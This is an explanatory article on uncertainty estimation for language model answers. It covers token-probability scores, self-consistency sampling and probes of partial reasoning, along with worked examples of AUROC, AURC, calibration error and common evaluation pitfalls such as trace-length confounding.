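# Estimating Uncertainty in Language Model Answers: Token Confidence, Repeated Sampling and Probes of Partial Reasoning

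## What the score estimates and the three kinds of evidence for it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer piece by piece, and many current models write out their reasoning first. The reasoning can be fluent and still end in a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. Uncertainty estimation, also called uncertainty quantification, is the attempt to score each answer by how likely it is to be correct. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest use, in which a system replies "I do not know" when the score falls below a threshold. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists other uses: checking the answer against an outside source, passing the question to a stronger model,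 or handing the case to a human expert.

The evidence for the score can come from the probabilities the model computed as it wrote, from comparing several separately written solutions, or from the answer the model gives when someone stops it partway. Each of these can bear on correctness because of how a model produces text.

### How a model writes an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step, the model takes in the question and its own output so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Xia and colleagues write this step as p = Softmax(f(x, r)), where f is the model, x is the prompt and r is the tokens already written. The program picks one token according to p, appends it and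 repeats until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and sampling at a very low temperature is close to greedy decoding.

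When asked "What is 17 × 24?", a model might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408." After "17 × 20 =", it may put nearly all the probability on 340, while after "17 × 4 =" it may spread the probability over 68, 64 and a few others. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats a peaked distribution as a sign of low uncertainty about the next token and a flat one as a sign of high uncertainty. The trace is the reasoning text before the final answer. A complete trace runs up to that answer, and a prefix is the part from the start to a chosen cut point.

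### Why two runs can differ

Each token in a trace is sampled at random, so two traces almost never match word for word. If each of 100 tokens had probability 0.95 when the program picked it, the chance of drawing the same 100 tokens again would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. Most of the differences are harmless rewording, but occasionally one changes the answer. For example, a second run draws 64 where the first drew 68, then correctly adds 340 and 64 and returns 404. The error carries through to the answer because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Ou and colleagues point out that traces with inconsistent reasoning also sometimes arrive at the same answer.

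Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but a public service may still give different answers to the same prompt. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load. That number affects the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. A different answer on a rerun is therefore not necessarily the result of a user's mistake. These differences can't replace deliberate sampling, because nobody controls how often they occur.

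### Why stored text is cheap to reuse

A language model uses hardware much more efficiently when reading text than when writing it. In the reading phase, called prefill, the hardware processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. In the writing phase, called decode, it produces one token per step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that decode is wasteful because the chip has to reload the model's large weight matrices from memory for each token.

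During both phases the model stores intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them when processing later tokens. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how servers manage this store, gives its size as about 320 kibibytes per token for one type of 70-billion-parameter model, or 40 gibibytes for a prompt of 128K tokens.

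Prefix caching keeps the stored results after a request has finished and reuses them when a new request begins with the same tokens. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) gives standing instructions and worked examples as typical text to reuse. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the serving program cuts text into blocks and labels each block by its own tokens and everything before it, so a change in the first word prevents the reuse of every later block. Only full blocks can be reused, so with blocks of four tokens, a new prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an old one saves the work for eight. Reuse does not change the outputs. The server discards the least recently used blocks when it needs room.

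Caching reduces the time spent reading existing text but not the time spent generating new tokens, according to the vLLM documentation. This difference matters when choosing a method. If a trace has run to 2,000 tokens, the model can reuse all of that stored text and generate perhaps ten new tokens to give one more short answer at the end. Sampling a second trace requires generating about another 2,000 tokens, with only the question to reuse.

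### What the score is a score of

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, define the task in terms general enough to cover all the methods. A model receives a problem x and returns a response y = (r, a), where r is the trace and a the final answer. A scoring function u(x, y) assigns that response a number between 0 and 1. People who build or test the function have a reference answer and a checking program, which labels each response right or wrong. The function has neither when it is in use, but it can use the problem, the response and any other information it can get from the model. A calculator can check the answer to 17 × 24, so that example only illustrates how scoring works. The score matters for questions where checking is impossible or impractical to do every time.

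The score applies to a single answer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty U(x), a property of the question, from confidence C(x, s), which concerns a particular output s. A model asked repeatedly to name a prime number will give varied answers, though nearly all may be right. When a question has one correct answer, as in multiplication, spread across answers and doubt about any one of them tend to go together, but they are still different quantities. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) similarly notes that repeated sampling scores a question rather than a trace. If a system returns the majority answer, the majority's share of the votes describes that answer. But if the system returns the first trace's answer and a different answer wins the vote, the winner's share describes an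 answer the user never saw.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, turn this into a rule that the score and the correctness label must refer to the same answer to the same question. They also measured the effect of breaking this rule. Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, under the prompt that had produced the model's answer, lowered the average token-based score by 0.458 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test with this error could make a method look far better or worse than it is.

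### Three families

Suppose a model has returned an answer to "What is 17 × 24?" and someone wants a score for it.

One option is token confidence, which uses the probability each token in the trace had when the program picked it. This needs no further generation. It can be worth checking the whole trace, because an error may show up as a low probability early on. Once a model has mistakenly written 17 × 4 = 64, the final 404 can have a very high probability because it is the correct sum of 340 and 64.

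Another option is to ask the model the question eight times, let each trace finish, and compare only the final answers. Agreement is the degree to which these answers match. Self-consistency, the common form of this method, takes the most frequent answer and uses its share of the votes as the confidence. Voting can correct a slip in one trace but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

The remaining option is to interrupt the model's reasoning. The experimenter cuts the trace after "17 × 20 = 340", marks the reasoning as finished, adds a cue such as "The final answer is", and records the model's short reply, called a forced answer. Alternatively, the experimenter lets the model continue reasoning from the cut, perhaps several times, and compares the continuations. Both methods are called prefix probes. If the model already gives 408 at the cut, it did not need the later written steps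 to reach that answer.

Yu and colleagues draw this three-way division, and three axes describe it.

| Family | Passive or active | One trace or several | Complete or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Passive | One | Usually complete |
| Agreement | Passive | Several | Complete |
| Prefix probe | Active | One, reopened at one or more points | Partial |

A passive method, as the term is used here, lets every trace run undisturbed and works with the output. An active method feeds text back into the model and makes it respond from a point the experimenter chooses. Agreement is passive even though it needs seven extra traces, because none of them is fed back into the model. If "active" meant "generates more text", agreement would count as active, so it is safer to ask separately whether a method needs extra generation.

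Yu and colleagues also use this division to motivate their own method. Three yes-or-no axes allow eight combinations, and the families cover only three. Their method covers a fourth, which is active and uses a single complete trace.

### How the surveys divide the same methods

Two surveys from 2025 classify the methods differently. Xia and colleagues divide them into four classes. Verbalizing methods ask the model for its confidence, and latent information methods use token probabilities or other internal quantities. Consistency-based methods compare several responses, and semantic clustering methods first group the responses by meaning. The first two classes are defined by what the user can get from the model, and the last two by how the user compares samples. Liu and colleagues classify methods by how much computation they need (one round of generation, several rounds, an additional model,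 or further training) and by the source of uncertainty (the input, the reasoning, the model's parameters or the prediction). They also label each method white-box if it needs the model's internals, or black-box if it needs only the output text.

The schemes classify semantic entropy differently. This method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Xia and colleagues classify it as semantic clustering. Liu and colleagues list it as a white-box method for prediction uncertainty that needs several rounds and an additional model. Yu and colleagues place it with self-consistency among the sampling methods.

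Grouping methods by the access they require helps users find those that work through a commercial interface that returns only text. Grouping them by computation helps operators find those they have the resources to run. Grouping them by the source of the uncertainty helps in choosing a remedy, since an ambiguous question calls for clarification and missing knowledge calls for looking something up. None of these schemes separates methods that read a reasoning trace from those that intervene in it. Grouping by computation would also put a forced answer with full resampling, because both use several rounds of generation, although a forced answer may add only a few tokens.

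The kind of evidence a method uses also doesn't fully determine what access to the model it needs. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of confidence methods for medical consultation, covers 27 methods, of which 10 work at the token level, 13 compare responses and four rely on the model's own statement of confidence. Eleven of the 27 are black-box, and 16 are white-box, meaning they need the model's internals. Even if all 10 token-level methods are white-box, at least six of the others must be too. A method that samples several responses therefore won't necessarily run on a closed model.

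### Cases that fit badly

Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase in which the model states how sure it is. Wang and Zhang distinguish a numeric form, such as "Confidence: 0.78", from a linguistic one, such as "I am not very sure", which someone must convert into a number, say 0.3. In one numeric variant, the model divides its confidence among several candidate answers and "none of the above", in shares that sum to 1. These methods take little compute and require only the model's text output. According to Wang and Zhang, their main weakness is that the stated confidence may reflect a style of communication the model learned in training instead of its actual chance of being right.

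Yu and colleagues class verbalized confidence as a passive single-trace method. That is reasonable when the model gives the number in its original response, but less so when a second prompt asks for it. Either way, verbalized confidence is best kept separate from token confidence, because the two can rank the same answers quite differently. Kim and Kang compared them in 20 combinations of model and dataset. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In eight of the 20 combinations, this change clearly reversed which score was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A claim that one score beats the other therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt.

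A score can also combine token probabilities with the model's statement of its own confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the probability P(d) of each digit d that a model could use to state its confidence, and computes a weighted average: c is the sum, for d from 0 to 9, of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05). A model that puts 0.6 on the digit 8 and 0.4 on the digit 5 gets 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.73.

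P(True) is harder to classify. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the word "True". Xia and colleagues count it as latent information, and Kim and Kang mention it alongside stated confidence. Yu and colleagues discuss it under passive methods, although they list an extra pass through the model for it. It is active by the axes above, because the question about truth was not in the original run.

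The word "probe" can be confusing because the literature also uses it for small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. These classifiers predict whether an answer is right. Unlike probes of partial reasoning, they don't interrupt the model or generate text, so they are passive, single-trace methods. They need access to the model's internals and a set of labelled answers to train on, which plain token confidence does not. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts them in an extra row outside its numbered families.

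Measuring token confidence over an early window, such as the first few hundred tokens, uses a prefix but is still passive, because the probabilities already exist and the model generates nothing new. In a prefix probe, the model generates new text from the end of the prefix, regardless of how long the prefix or the reply is.

In re-elicitation, the user asks for the answer a second time after the reasoning is finished and compares it with the first answer. Like a forced answer, this is an active method, but the cue comes after the reasoning is complete, a combination that Yu and colleagues found unused. Re-elicitation therefore tests whether the finished trace leads to the same answer again, whereas an interruption tests how much of the trace the model needed to reach its answer.

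Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) use a last hybrid method in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. For up to 20 steps of a trace, they give the model the question and all earlier steps, sample ten continuations of at most 200 tokens, and compute the share that a judge finds consistent with the original step. This measures agreement, but each continuation starts from a prefix, so the method belongs with the prefix probes. They also ran a token-probability estimator and one that combines token probabilities with hidden states on the same traces, and the results diverged. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the hidden-state estimator averaged 0.820 on a set of very hard expert questions, where the model got 11 percent right, and 0.766 on a set of legal questions, where it got 82 percent right. The continuation method put the two sets in the opposite order, averaging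 0.700 on the expert questions and 0.809 on the legal ones. A difference in scale cannot explain this reversal. Gani and colleagues use these averages over reasoning steps as stand-ins for the model's internal confidence, but a step can be stable or probable without leading to a correct answer.

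## Testing whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones

The same test works for every kind of score and has six steps.

1. Collect questions with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics or multiple-choice exams.
2. Set some of them aside for fitting. Anything adjustable (a trained classifier, a rescaling, a threshold) gets its settings from these questions only.
3. Generate responses to the remaining questions, and record the model, prompt, temperature and token limit.
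4. Grade every response against the reference answer.
5. Compute each score for exactly those responses.
6. Compare the scores with the grades.

A strict version of step 2 uses different datasets for training and testing. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained their scores on 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested them on about 52,000 questions from six others.

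Step 5 is easy to get wrong when some methods generate their own answers. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on one small Llama model. On grade-school word problems, answer accuracy ranged from 65 to 78 percent depending on the method, so some of the difference between two scores may come from the answers.

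### Measures of ranking

Suppose a model answers five test questions, the answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the answers scored 0.7 and 0.4 are wrong. Accuracy is 0.6.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. If the right answer scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.6 and the wrong answer scores 0.7, AUROC is 5/6, or 0.833. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Some methods output uncertainty, where a higher number means more doubt. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, warns that getting the direction wrong turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28.

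The risk–coverage curve is closer to how an operator uses a score. Coverage is the share of answers the operator keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Keeping the top one, two, three, four and five answers gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all coverage levels, here 0.197, and lower is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that rejecting answers at random leaves the risk at the overall error rate at every coverage level, so the random baseline is 0.4. Even the best possible order gives 0.13, because high coverage includes the two wrong answers. The prediction rejection ratio, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists among current measures, is the share of the possible improvement over random that the score achieves. Here it is (0.197 − 0.4) / (0.13 − 0.4), or about 0.75. An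 operator with a fixed error tolerance may prefer to measure coverage at a target risk. If one error in four is acceptable, this score lets the operator keep 80 percent of the answers.

AURC gives heavy weight to a confident error, because few other answers have been kept when the error is added. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the number of errors kept by the total number of answers instead of the number kept. The resulting area equals (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)², where acc is accuracy. The first term is the part due to ranking, and the second is the part due to the model's error rate. For the five answers, the area is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12.

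A vote share over eight sampled traces can take at most eight values, so answers often have tied scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that one existing program for AURC orders tied answers arbitrarily, which adds considerable noise. Accepting or rejecting all answers with the same score together fixes this.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, compares the share of kept answers that are right (precision) with the share of all right answers that the operator keeps (recall). One common way to compute it is to average the precision at each right answer. In this example, that is the average of 1, 1 and 3/4, or 0.917. A score with no information gets 0.6, the accuracy, so PR-AUC values from tests with different accuracies are not comparable. The tester can also make the wrong answers the target and read the ranking from the bottom,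 which gives 0.833 against a baseline of 0.4. This second version is more useful when 95 percent of answers are right, because the first then has a baseline of 0.95 and almost no room to improve.

Once a test includes one ranking measure, adding a measure of calibration is more informative than adding another ranking measure. For example, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a nearly perfect correlation between two ranking measures, AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio.

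### Measures of calibration

A score is calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers that get 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) checks this by sorting answers into bins by score. It takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

ECE depends on the number of bins. Suppose five answers are split into two bins at a score of 0.5. The upper bin holds four answers with an average score of 0.75, and three of the four are right, so its gap is zero. The lower bin holds one wrong answer with a score of 0.4, so ECE is 1/5 × 0.4 = 0.08. With ten bins, each answer has its own bin and ECE rises to 0.36. Larger tests reduce this effect but don't remove it.

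The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's score and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the five answers here, it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.172. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration.

| Measure | The five answers | A constant score of 0.6 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
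| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.197 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| PR-AUC, right answers as target | 0.917 | 0.6 | 1 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.172 | 0.24 | 0 |

A score that equals the model's accuracy for every answer has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to trust. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) and *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) both make this objection to ECE. Another reason Devic and colleagues prefer AUROC is that it stays the same whether a tester translates "very likely" as 0.90 or 0.99, while ECE and the Brier score change.

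A score can also rank answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. Suppose three right answers score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and two wrong ones score 0.96 and 0.95. AUROC is a perfect 1, but the average score is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.6, so ECE with ten bins is 0.37. Rescaling can fix this. The tester uses the fitting questions to draw a rising curve from raw score to observed accuracy, then reads new scores off the curve. A strictly rising curve never changes the order of the answers, so AUROC, AURC and PR-AUC don't change. For the same reason, rescaling can't fix poor ranking. If a score carries no information about which answers are right, rescaling can at best give every answer the same score, equal to the overall accuracy.

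A rescaling is also less reliable when the new questions differ from those used to fit it. Matta and colleagues point out that a score can be calibrated over a whole benchmark but far off on one topic within it. Changing the model can also worsen calibration. When Althoubi fitted a combined score on answers from the Gemma-3 model family and applied it to the Olmo-3 family, ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination fitted on Olmo-3 itself. Ranking was much less affected, with AUROC between 0.806 and 0.864 in five of six such transfers between families.

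### Easy questions or right responses

A score may have a high AUROC because it picks out the questions a model tends to get right, or because it picks out the right response among several to the same question. *CALIBER* (2026) writes the question-level target as P(c = 1 | x), the chance of a correct answer given only the question x, and the response-level target as P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), the chance given also the trace z and the answer ŷ.

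*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are right, and all ten score 1. One response to the hard question is right, and all ten score 0. Pooling the responses gives ten right and ten wrong, or 100 pairs of one right and one wrong response. In 81 pairs, a right response to the easy question scores higher than a wrong response to the hard one. Another 18 pairs compare responses to the same question. These are ties, which count as half each and add 9. In the last pair, the right response to the hard question scores lower than the wrong response to the easy one. The pooled AUROC is therefore 90/100, or 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5 because every response has the same score.

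This score would work well for deciding which questions to send to a human expert, but it would not help choose the best of ten responses to the same question. To measure performance on these two tasks separately, Zhou and colleagues compute AUROC within each question that has both right and wrong responses, and average the results. To compare questions, they use a concordance index, which is the chance that, of two questions with different accuracies, the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher average score. The score in the example gets a perfect 1 on this index. In their measurements, token confidence worked better for comparing questions than for comparing responses to the same question.

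A test with one response per question only compares answers to different questions, so it can't show whether a score separates right and wrong answers to the same question. Pooling easy and hard datasets also inflates the result, because a score can get a high AUROC just by distinguishing school arithmetic from olympiad problems. Computing AUROC for each dataset before averaging removes this advantage.

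The accuracy of a voting system cannot replace either measurement. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five responses give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the one right response scores 2. The score ranks the right response above every wrong one, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

### Where the numbers mislead

Trace length is the most common confounder. Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, though the two overlap heavily. *U-Space* (2026) reports median wrong-to-right length ratios between 1.33 and 4.79 on four benchmarks. Length alone can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Devic and colleagues tested it on reasoning models across ten datasets and found that its average AUROC was within two or three points of that of the models' stated confidence. It was also still somewhat predictive among questions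 of similar difficulty. Althoubi measured AUROCs for length between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice.

The two studies disagree about where the signal comes from. Devic and colleagues found little of it in models without reasoning training, and they attribute it to that training. On 500 mathematics problems, Althoubi found almost no difference between reasoning models, with an average AUROC of 0.872, and other models, with 0.878. He argues that the results differ because length varies much more on open-ended mathematics than on the mostly short-answer questions in the earlier study. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study varied the answer format while keeping the questions the same.

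Trace length is fine as a score for someone who only wants one that takes little compute. The problem arises when a new score takes more compute but mostly measures length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the traces of one model and got an AUROC of 0.807. After he removed the part of the count that length could predict, AUROC fell to 0.474. A tester should report length alone as a baseline, then either remove its effect or compare only traces of similar length. The tester should also check token limits, because a trace that hits the limit may have no final answer, and the grader then marks it wrong for being long.

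When a model makes few errors, the test has few wrong answers to compare with right ones, and PR-AUC for right answers is high whichever score is used. When it makes many errors on a multiple-choice test, some of its right answers are lucky guesses, which no score can distinguish from unlucky ones. Althoubi uses this to derive a ceiling on AUROC. If a model has accuracy a, a blind guess succeeds with probability c, and the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, it knows a share K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers. The best possible AUROC is then K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6 percent right on a set of four-option science questions, so K is 0.18 and the ceiling is 0.735. Its measured AUROC for agreement was 0.605, which is weak, but less so when compared with this ceiling than with 1.

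AUROC is imprecise on small test sets. AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, has 30 problems a year. If a model solves 24, six wrong answers remain, and each accounts for a sixth of the AUROC. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 0.17. Sampling eight responses per problem yields 240 responses, but responses to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Althoubi therefore computes confidence intervals by resampling whole problems, each with all its responses.

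Random grading errors bring the measured AUROCs of good and bad methods closer together but keep their order the same on average. If half the answers are right and the grader mislabels 10 percent at random, a true AUROC of 0.9 measures as 0.82, and a true 0.7 as 0.66. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors correlated with the score are worse. Some graders measure word overlap with a short reference answer and so mark down long answers. Some scores also fall with length. A long right answer then gets a low score and a "wrong" label, and the test counts this as a success for the score.

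Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, four models and four datasets, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Answer length was competitive as an uncertainty score under word-overlap graders but came last when a language model did the grading. Language model graders also matched human labels most closely on 450 samples, so the researchers recommend using them after checking them against human judgement on the task at hand. Where the task allows it, exact matching of a number or option letter avoids the effect of answer length on grading.

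Comparisons between trained and untrained scores need the most suspicion. A trained score is fitted to labelled answers, and if those resemble the test questions, some of its advantage comes from the resemblance. Althoubi fitted a score combining six signals on one mathematics dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.0118 higher than that of plain agreement across all five datasets, including the one used for fitting, but 0.0003 lower across the other four. A fair evaluation reports how many labels a method used and tests it on data from a different source.

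### What the broad benchmarks found

The comparison with the most models is from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law, and compared three scores that need only one response: the average token probability, a number stated by the model, and the hedging language in the response as rated by a second model. Hedging language did best on both AUROC and ECE, by roughly 10 percent over the runner-up. The hedging score's AUROC and ECE were nearly uncorrelated across models, so a well-calibrated model was no more likely to rank its answers well. Highly accurate models did not always give good uncertainty estimates either.

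In the hedging test, small models often ignored the instructions, and the rating model tended to mark such responses as highly uncertain. Many of these responses were wrong, so marking them as uncertain raised AUROC even though they expressed no real doubt. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked the rating model only in a small experiment.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested methods for estimating confidence in the answers of six reasoning models, using 347,496 traces from medical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions. Most of the methods were classifiers trained on the trace text or on the model's internal states. The best AUROC was 0.672, meaning that a random right answer scored higher than a random wrong one only about two times in three. The lowest ECE was 0.148. The models' stated confidence, which needed no training, had an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE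 of 0.279. On one set of medical exam questions, nearly every method was badly calibrated.

They conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration, but it is hard to see among their best-scoring methods. The method with the best ECE had an AUROC of 0.670, only 0.002 below the highest, while the averages varied by 0.03 or 0.04 from model to model. The more important finding is that the highest AUROC was only 0.672, though this doesn't cover agreement between traces, which they left out because of the computation it requires.

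Smaller studies that did include repeated sampling reached different results. Matta and colleagues took 16 responses from one reasoning model to each of 1,500 short factual questions. Agreement among the responses had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for P(True). On trivia questions, Hobelsberger and colleagues found that the probability of the whole answer did better than agreement, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.793. That probability comes from writing the answer, whereas P(True) comes from judging it afterwards. In results from Ou and colleagues, the better method depends on the measure. On one benchmark with a very small Llama model, a method that compares sampled responses had a better AUROC than sequence probability (0.753 against 0.667) but a worse ECE (0.431 against 0.273).

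Hobelsberger and colleagues also report how accuracy changes when low-confidence answers are discarded. They multiplied an uncertainty based on token probability by the disagreement among samples, converted the result to a confidence, and kept only answers above 0.8. On the grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 68 to 89 percent, but the threshold kept only 39 percent of the answers. On trivia questions, accuracy rose from 61 to 87 percent, and the threshold kept 53 percent.

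## Computing confidence from the tokens of one trace

Computing token confidence takes four steps.

1. While the model writes, store the log-probability of the chosen token at each position, along with those of the most probable candidates (often 20).
2. Turn the stored numbers at each position into a score for that position.
3. Choose which positions count, such as all of them, the last 2,048 or only the final answer.
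4. Combine the scores of those positions into one number for the trace.

Step 1 is easiest during generation, but only if the model or service exposes the token probabilities. Recovering them later requires running the whole trace through the model again.

### Scoring one position

Let p(yₜ) be the probability of the token chosen at position t, and let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₖ be the probabilities of the k most probable candidates there. All logarithms are natural.

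The simplest score for a token yₜ is its log-probability, log p(yₜ). Averaging this over the n tokens of a trace gives the mean log-probability, (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ). Perplexity is exp(−mean log-probability), so it ranks traces in the reverse order.

The other common scores describe the shape of the whole distribution and don't depend on which token the program drew.

- **Entropy** is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. It is low when one token dominates. With only the top k candidates stored, Zhou and colleagues sum over the probabilities as they are, while Yu and colleagues first rescale them to add up to 1.
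- **Self-certainty** measures how far the distribution is from uniform. The full version is −(1/V) Σ log(V × pⱼ), where V is the vocabulary size. The top-k version is −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ. Both rise as the lower-ranked candidates become less probable.
- **The margin** is p₁ − p₂, or log p₁ − log p₂ in its logarithmic form.
- **The logit gap** is log p₁ − log pₖ. Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and this difference equals the difference between the two logits. Zhou and colleagues use the gap between the first and twentieth candidates.

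These scores can rank positions differently by certainty. Suppose the four most probable candidates have probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 at position A, and 0.50, 0.48, 0.001 and 0.0001 at position B.

| Score | Position A | Position B | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the top four | 0.40 | 0.71 | A |
| Margin | 0.85 | 0.02 | A |
| Self-certainty over the top four | 2.80 | 4.39 | B |
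| Logit gap, first to fourth | 4.50 | 8.52 | B |

At position B, the model splits the probability almost evenly between two tokens and gives almost none to the rest. Entropy and the margin are sensitive to this even split, while self-certainty and the logit gap mostly reflect how improbable the remaining tokens are. The choice between the two tokens is harmless if they are "so" and "therefore", but it may decide the answer if they are 68 and 64 in the middle of a multiplication. None of the four scores can distinguish these cases.

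Zhou and colleagues compared four scores on five reasoning models: the logit gap, self-certainty, entropy and the top candidate's log-probability. For two Qwen3 models and the larger of two Gemma 4 models, the logit gap and self-certainty were better than the other two scores at identifying which questions the model tends to get right and which of several responses to one question is correct. Entropy and the top log-probability were near or below chance at the second task. The scores differed little for the smaller Gemma 4 model, and for GPT-OSS-20B all four were near chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses to the same question. The score that works best for one model may therefore not be useful for another.

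Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. They sampled up to 64 responses per mathematics question from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and returned the response with the highest score. Accuracy kept rising up to 64 samples with self-certainty, but levelled off or fell after 16 with the other scores. Perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer. Many of these repeated themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict.

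### From many positions to one number

Suppose a model writes five tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.98 and 0.99. The product of these probabilities is 0.25, which is the probability of drawing exactly this sequence. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of the product, is 0.76. Taking the exponential of the mean log-probability (−0.278) gives the same value. The minimum probability is 0.30.

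The product of the token probabilities shrinks as a trace gets longer, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. A trace of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.99 each has a product of 0.00004. A trace of five tokens with probability 0.5 each has a product of 0.03, which is over 700 times higher even though each token had a much lower probability.

The geometric mean removes this effect but can hide a weak step. If all 100 tokens of a trace have probability 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.98. Replacing one of them with a token at 0.30 lowers the mean only to 0.968. The score therefore stays high even if that token is a wrong digit that makes the final answer wrong.

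The minimum does fall, from 0.98 to 0.30. But almost every long trace sampled at random contains a few improbable words that don't matter, so its minimum is low anyway. As a compromise, *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities of only the least probable 10 percent of tokens. In this example, that average falls from 0.98 to 0.912.

Another compromise is to average token confidence over windows of neighbouring tokens and use the lowest average as the trace's confidence. In a long window, one odd word barely changes the average, but repeated uncertainty clearly lowers it. The window must be shorter than the trace, or its average is just that of the whole trace. For this reason, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) cut a 2,048-token window to 64 tokens for short school mathematics problems.

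The tail is the last part of the trace, either a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share. Some methods score only the final answer. Zhou and colleagues averaged the logit gap over different parts of the same traces. For four of the five models, the average over the answer tokens was best at distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question. Kang and colleagues argue that averaging over the whole trace can also catch early mistakes, because an early error lowers self-certainty in the steps that follow. They illustrate this with a single quadratic equation, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

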